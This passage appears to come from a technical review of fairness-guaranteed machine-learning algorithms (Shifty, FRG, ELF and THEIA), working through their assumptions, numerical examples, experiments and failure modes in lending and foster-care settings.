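The other reproduction, by Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a new dataset and a different classifier. According to the summary in their code repository, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data helps Shifty avoid NSF, so the safety claim is better supported than the claims about usefulness.

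### Where the guarantee can fail

The most obvious danger is an interval that misses the true share. The original experiments incidentally show how easily this can happen. In the census data, the interval for the smaller sex group under uncertain shifts ran from 16.2% to 66.1%, but in the known-shift experiment that group fell to 15%. In the student data, the interval for the largest racial group started at 61.0%, but the known shift took that group to 60%. The two kinds of experiment were separate, so the mismatches are not errors. But a user who chose those wide intervals and then met the known shifts would have had no fairness guarantee.

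Changes within groups are harder to guard against because the user has no interval to widen. If a recession makes the bank's model wrongly refuse 15% of urban women who would repay and 45% of rural ones, the overall rate is 21% even if the split stays at 80/20. A user who expects two attributes to shift at once can treat each combination, such as young rural applicants, as its own group, though some groups will then have few records.

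Small groups also make the t-test's assumption that averages are normally distributed less reliable. Take the student group that grew from 0.6% to 30%, and suppose a model produces the unfair outcome for 40% of its members and 12% of everyone else. After the shift, the overall rate of unfair outcomes is 0.204, just over a limit of 0.20. A test set of 1,000 has about six members of the group, and there is about a 9% chance that none of the 1,000 records is a group member with the unfair outcome. The weighted average is then about 0.08 with a margin of about 0.01, so the unfair model passes easily. The result depends on about six records, even though 1,000 would normally seem ample for a t-test. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail with very small training sets and recommend exact bounds there. The example suggests that a small group can cause the same problem in a larger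 dataset.

The weights depend on how common the event ξ is in each group. The algorithm has to estimate this from the data, but the theorem assumes the weights are known. The implementation details in the paper's appendix contain no correction for the estimation error, and the t-test's margin makes no separate allowance for it. In the earlier example, women who would repay made up 15% of rural applicants. If the sample shows 12%, which is not unusual with 200 rural records, the estimated rate after the shift falls from 0.20 to about 0.186.

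For uncertain shifts, Shifty also relies on a numerical search, simplicial homology optimization, to find the worst shares. The search eventually converges to the true worst case, but if it stops early, it can miss that case and produce a bound that is too low. This risk is small with two groups, because only one share can vary, and larger with many groups. The experiments are unlikely to expose the problem, because the researchers used the same search method to find the worst shift when they evaluated the models.

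### Limits on change within groups

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) studies a change that Shifty assumes does not happen, a shift in the distribution of features and labels within each protected group. It examines how unfair any existing model could become if that shift is limited. Its measure of unfairness does not depend on group sizes, so it stays the same if nothing within the groups changes.

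One bound from Chen and colleagues multiplies how far each group may move by how fast unfairness can grow as that group moves, then adds the results to the current unfairness. Suppose the approval gap is 0.03 and can grow by at most 0.5 per unit of movement in either group. If men's distribution moves by at most 0.05 and women's by at most 0.10, the gap after the shift is at most 0.03 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.105. Chen and colleagues checked such bounds against real changes in US census data between 2014 and 2018, a kind of check the Shifty experiments did not include. They found they could estimate useful bounds even where their simplifying assumptions held only roughly.

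The bounds start from the model's true unfairness in the old population, so they have no δ and do not account for sampling error. They also require a bank to specify how far the joint distribution of rural incomes and repayments might move. The bank has little evidence for that, whereas it can base an interval for its rural share on a census or a business plan.

### Data that stay fair in later tasks

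Like Shifty, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees) considers a worst case, but over models rather than populations. Organisations often convert raw records into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises each person, and pass it to others who build their own models. The original organisation cannot test those models in advance, so FRG limits the largest demographic-parity gap that any model built on the representation could have. Its constraint objective is that largest gap minus the tolerance ε.

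The first version, in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), used mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the protected attribute. If it reveals little, no later model can treat the groups very differently. The safety test computes an upper bound on the mutual information and compares it with the value that corresponds to ε. The test covers every possible model, but *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), the paper on FRG, says such bounds are typically loose and impractical if the representation must stay useful.

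The 2025 version trains an adversary, a model that predicts the protected attribute from the representation. This works because the gap of any yes-or-no model equals the absolute covariance between its predictions and the protected attribute, divided by the attribute's variance. The model with the largest gap is therefore the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with the attribute. If the best possible adversary guesses "man" for 60% of men and 45% of women, no lending or hiring model built on the same representation can have a gap above 0.15.

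FRG trains the adversary on the candidate-selection data. The safety test then pairs held-out records from the two groups, computes the difference between the adversary's predictions in each pair, and builds a confidence interval for the average difference. FRG returns the representation only if both ends of the interval are within ε of zero.

In experiments on three datasets, each with two or three prediction tasks, FRG kept unfairness within the limit with the required probability. Each of the six other methods either broke the limit with probability at least 0.1 or predicted less well.

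FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, while the experiments use a trained approximation. If ε is 0.10 and the trained adversary reaches a gap of 0.08 when a better one could reach 0.12, an unfair representation can pass no matter how much data the test uses. Shifty's search for the worst shares carries a similar risk, but it varies only a few numbers, whereas FRG's adversary must do at least as well as every possible model. The 2023 version avoids this risk but has looser bounds. Luo and colleagues also assume that every later task draws on the same population, so a representation that passes with mostly urban records has no guarantee once half the applicants are rural.

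## ELF: fairness in the later effects of decisions

A lending rule can satisfy a static fairness definition, which uses only decisions and labels, and still leave the group that the definition is meant to protect worse off. A borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score than someone the bank turned away. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) works out when this harm occurs, assuming that the effect of a loan is known. ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) doesn't need that assumption because it learns the effects from records of an earlier model's decisions.

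### How a fair rule can do harm

Liu and colleagues model one round of lending, in which an applicant's credit score determines the chance of repayment. Repaying raises the score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100. A loan then helps an applicant on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits only if the chance is above 80%. A tenth of all applicants belong to a disadvantaged group with this make-up:

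| Share of the group | Chance of repayment | Average change in score after a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | +35 |
| 20% | 0.7 | +5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −40 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to the top 30% of the disadvantaged group, and the group's average score rises by 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. In the larger group, 80% of applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the rest are bad risks. Under demographic parity, the bank profits most by lending to 80% of each group, because turning away good customers in the larger group would cost more than the extra defaults in the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group's average score then changes by 10.5 + 1 − 0.3 × 40 = −0.5 points.

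Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. In the example, the curve peaks when half the group gets loans and drops below zero at about 79%. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each put a group anywhere on its curve, depending on the groups' sizes and scores. In this model, lending for profit alone never lowers the average score if the bank's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, as it is here.

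Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This happens if a bank lending for profit alone would approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its members who would repay. Fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends that group too little to begin with.

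Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank instead choose the lending rate that most improves the group's average score while keeping lost profit within a limit. The bank would need to know how a loan changes the score of each kind of applicant, which it rarely knows.

### Records instead of a known effect

An ELF record contains a person's features, group and true label, the old model's prediction, and the delayed impact I. This is a number measured later, such as the person's savings rate two years after applying for a loan, with higher values being better. For a group A, the constraint objective is

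g(θ) = τ − E[I | group A],

where the expectation is for the new model and τ is the level the user requires. A user who wants to protect several groups adds a constraint for each.

Weber and colleagues suggest setting τ to the group's average impact under the old model, so that the new model must do at least as well. Treating NSF as fair then makes sense, because a bank that keeps its old model leaves every group's expected impact unchanged. However, if the group's credit scores were falling under the old model, a new model passes as long as the scores fall no faster. To rule out any decline, the bank could define I as the change in credit score and set τ to zero.

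An average can also hide harm to a minority within the group. Weber and colleagues note that a user could instead constrain the median, or the average among the worst-off cases, by combining ELF with existing methods for bounding those quantities. A user can also keep two groups' average impacts close by applying RobinHood's method of combining intervals.

ELF treats accuracy as a classification problem, because the records contain true labels. It treats impact as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an algorithm learns from the consequences of actions. The features describe the situation, the prediction is the action and the impact is the reward. ELF uses importance weights to estimate the new model's impact from the old model's records, as RobinHood does for rewards.

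RobinHood's tutoring experiment used a constraint of the same form. ELF applies it to classification, where the algorithm maximises accuracy on the labels while the constraint protects a separate outcome.

The fairness test subtracts the weighted impact from τ for each held-out record from the group, then computes an upper bound on the average. In the earlier importance-weight example, the old rule approves half of the applicants, the new one approves 80%, and the outcome is 10 after an approval and 5 after a refusal. Here the outcomes are savings as a percentage of income, and the bank sets τ to the old average of 7.5. The weighted impacts are 16 for approvals and 2 for refusals, so the differences are −8.5 and 5.5, which average −1.5 if half the records are approvals. With δ = 0.05, the model needs about 61 held-out records from the group to pass using the t-test, or about 170 using Hoeffding's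 inequality if savings can range from 0% to 10%.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on four assumptions about the data, besides those behind the bounds:

- Models predict from the features alone. Among people with the same features, the prediction does not depend on group or true label.
- An effect depends on the person and the prediction, whichever model made it. This could fail if loan officers often overruled the old model but trust the new one, because the same prediction would then lead to different decisions.
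- The old model had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make.
- The world has not changed since the bank collected the records.

ELF also needs the old model's probabilities, because it divides by them. A bank that trained the old model should have them.

### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster-care system. The classifier used five features about work and education to predict whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. In the imagined application, the prediction influences who gets financial aid. The constraints required the average impact on White youth and on Black youth to be no worse than under the old model, a logistic regression. For each group, δ was 0.1.

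The people in the records were real, but the researchers resampled the employment labels so that they depended on both race and the features. They also simulated the impacts, with this formula:

I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × noise.

The prediction is 1 for employment and 0 otherwise. The noise averages 2 for White youth and 1 for Black youth, and no model affects it. The weight α sets how much the prediction matters, and the main results use α = 0.9.

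The experiments compared ELF with Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, quasi-Seldonian classifiers and ordinary logistic regression. Together, the fairness methods covered five static definitions of fairness: demographic parity, disparate impact, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality.

In 500 trials at each dataset size, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. This is much stronger evidence than the 25 or 50 trials behind some results for Shifty and RobinHood, since an algorithm with a true failure rate of even 1% would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure. Some of the comparison algorithms always broke both constraints. The others always broke the constraint for Black youth and often broke the one for White youth.

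ELF never returned a model when it had fewer than 1,000 training cases, but it did so in 91% of trials when it had 4,096. With 1,000 cases, its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for rival methods, and the gap closed as the training data grew. An extra constraint required models to be at least 75% accurate. When Weber and colleagues lowered α towards zero, ELF returned models less often and their accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. It still never returned an unfair model.

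### What the simulated impacts test

Weber and colleagues do not spell out what their formula implies for the comparison with static methods, but it follows in a few steps. A group's expected impact is α times the share of the group predicted to find work, plus a constant that no model can change. The constant cancels when the old and new models are compared, which leaves

g(θ) = α × (old model's rate of predicting employment − new model's rate).

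For any α above zero, "no worse than before" therefore means that the new model predicts employment for each race at least as often as the old model did. A model that predicts employment for everyone always meets both constraints, so the 75% accuracy requirement is important.

A perfect classifier can violate these constraints. Suppose half of the Black youth find work, but the old model predicted that 55% would. A perfect classifier predicts employment for 50%, which satisfies equalized odds exactly but gives g = 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.045, which counts as unfair.

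The rival methods failed because they predicted employment less often than the old model did for at least one race, which they weren't required to avoid. The experiment confirms that enforcing a static fairness definition doesn't enforce a different constraint, but it gives little evidence about how often static methods harm people in practice. A more informative rival would be an ordinary Seldonian classifier with a constraint on the rate of employment predictions. It could compare the new and old models' rates on the same records, without any impact data. Comparing how much data it and ELF need would show how much more ELF needs because it isn't given the formula.

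ELF did not have the formula, so the experiment tests its statistics. The test gets harder as α shrinks. Suppose the old model predicts employment for White youth with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. The new model is fair at any α above zero, but ELF needs about 70 held-out records of White youth to confirm this when α = 0.9 and more than 6,000 when α = 0.1. At α = 0, predictions have no effect, so no model can improve on the old one.

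The simulation also leaves out the problem that motivated ELF. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan helps some people and harms others, so lending more can lower a group's average, whereas in the foster-care formula a prediction of employment helps everyone equally. A harder test would use impacts like those in the lending table above, where ELF would have to learn that extra loans help only up to a point.

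### The 2025 version

Weber and colleagues published a later version of ELF, called THEIA, at NeurIPS in 2025. It applies the same method to any measurable "repercussion", such as political polarisation caused by a social media feed. THEIA reverses ELF's sign convention, so lower values are better.

THEIA repeats the foster-care experiment with the same formula. Its accuracy was about 90% even with little data, and it returned a model 90% of the time with an eighth of the available records. As before, it never returned a model that broke a constraint.

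A second experiment used financial records of 250,000 people who had asked for loans. The classifier predicted whether a client would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and the constraints protected younger and older clients. This simulation was more demanding because extra income brought less and less benefit, and the effect of a prediction changed after the old model was deployed. THEIA still met both constraints in every trial, and it always returned a model when it had at least 0.4% of the data.

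That result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover cases where the link between predictions and effects changes, which Weber and colleagues leave to future work. A larger change, or one in another direction, could violate the constraints.

Both papers simulated the impacts. RobinHood's tutoring study comes closest of these experiments to a test on measured effects, but it measured them right after the lesson.

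### From the theorem to a real bank

The theorem treats τ as a fixed number, but in the experiments τ is an average over the same records that ELF learns from. This average has sampling error, and it includes the held-out records, so candidate selection indirectly uses them when it should not. For a new model close to the old one, the error makes the test stricter, because a lucky sample raises both averages. With the experiment's 60/40 split and δ = 0.1, a model identical to the old one would pass about 5% of the time, though δ allows 10%. The proof gives no such assurance for models that differ more.

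The bank could avoid this problem by subtracting the weighted impact from the unweighted one for each held-out record. The average of these differences estimates the old model's average impact minus the new one's, so the test would no longer need τ.

Cut-offs are a more serious obstacle. Weber and colleagues point out that many classifiers give every label some probability, which satisfies the support condition. But this helps only if the bank decides at random using those probabilities. Suppose the old model gives some applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and the bank approves everyone above 50%. They all get loans, and each later saves 10% of income. If a new model would approve them with probability 0.4, ELF gives each record a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and estimates average savings of 5%. This estimate doesn't reflect how refusal would affect their savings, because the bank never refused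 any of them.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given lending rate, a credit-score cut-off maximises both the bank's profit and the group's average score, if a loan's profit and its effect on the borrower's score both improve with the applicant's credit score. A bank that randomises its lending to collect data for ELF therefore gives up some profit and leaves the group's average score lower than it could be during that period.

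ELF also assumes that a decision's impact on one person does not depend on what happens to others. Suppose a foster-care agency divides $100,000 equally among everyone predicted to find work. The old model selects 100 people, who get $1,000 each. If the new model selects 160, each gets $625, but the old records cover only the effect of $1,000. According to UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* announcement, Metevier's doctoral work addresses the related problem of how to share a scarce resource fairly among groups over many rounds.

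Long waits make the records less reliable. A bank that measures savings two years after a decision can learn only from decisions at least two years old, and a change in interest rates or rents could alter how a loan affects a borrower. Shifty can correct for a change in the proportions of groups, but not for a change in how a loan affects the same kind of person. A shorter wait keeps the records more current but may miss the effects that matter most.

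### When the bank sees only some labels

ELF's records include a true label for everyone, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. The bank can still test the constraint on savings, because it can in principle measure the savings of people it refused. Accuracy is harder to estimate, and so is any added constraint that depends on repayment, such as a minimum accuracy or equal opportunity.

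Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a fairness gap of zero among approved applicants does not imply a gap of zero in the whole population. The problem is clearest for equal opportunity, which compares groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. Among approved applicants, that rate is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero, however many good applicants the bank refused.

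The bank could use another model to predict the missing labels, but errors in those predictions can create or hide a gap. Suppose the same share of people in two groups would repay. The bank refuses 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both. The bank then underestimates the overall share who would repay by 5 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, so it sees a 3-point gap that does not exist. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the observed gap and the distortion from prediction errors are each at most ω/2.

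The distortion depends on people whose labels the bank never saw, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by reweighting applicants approved under earlier policies. They based a reinforcement learning algorithm on this result. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and as profitable as an algorithm given every label. Like ELF, it depends on varied past decisions, and it encourages the bank to approve some applicants the bank would otherwise refuse.
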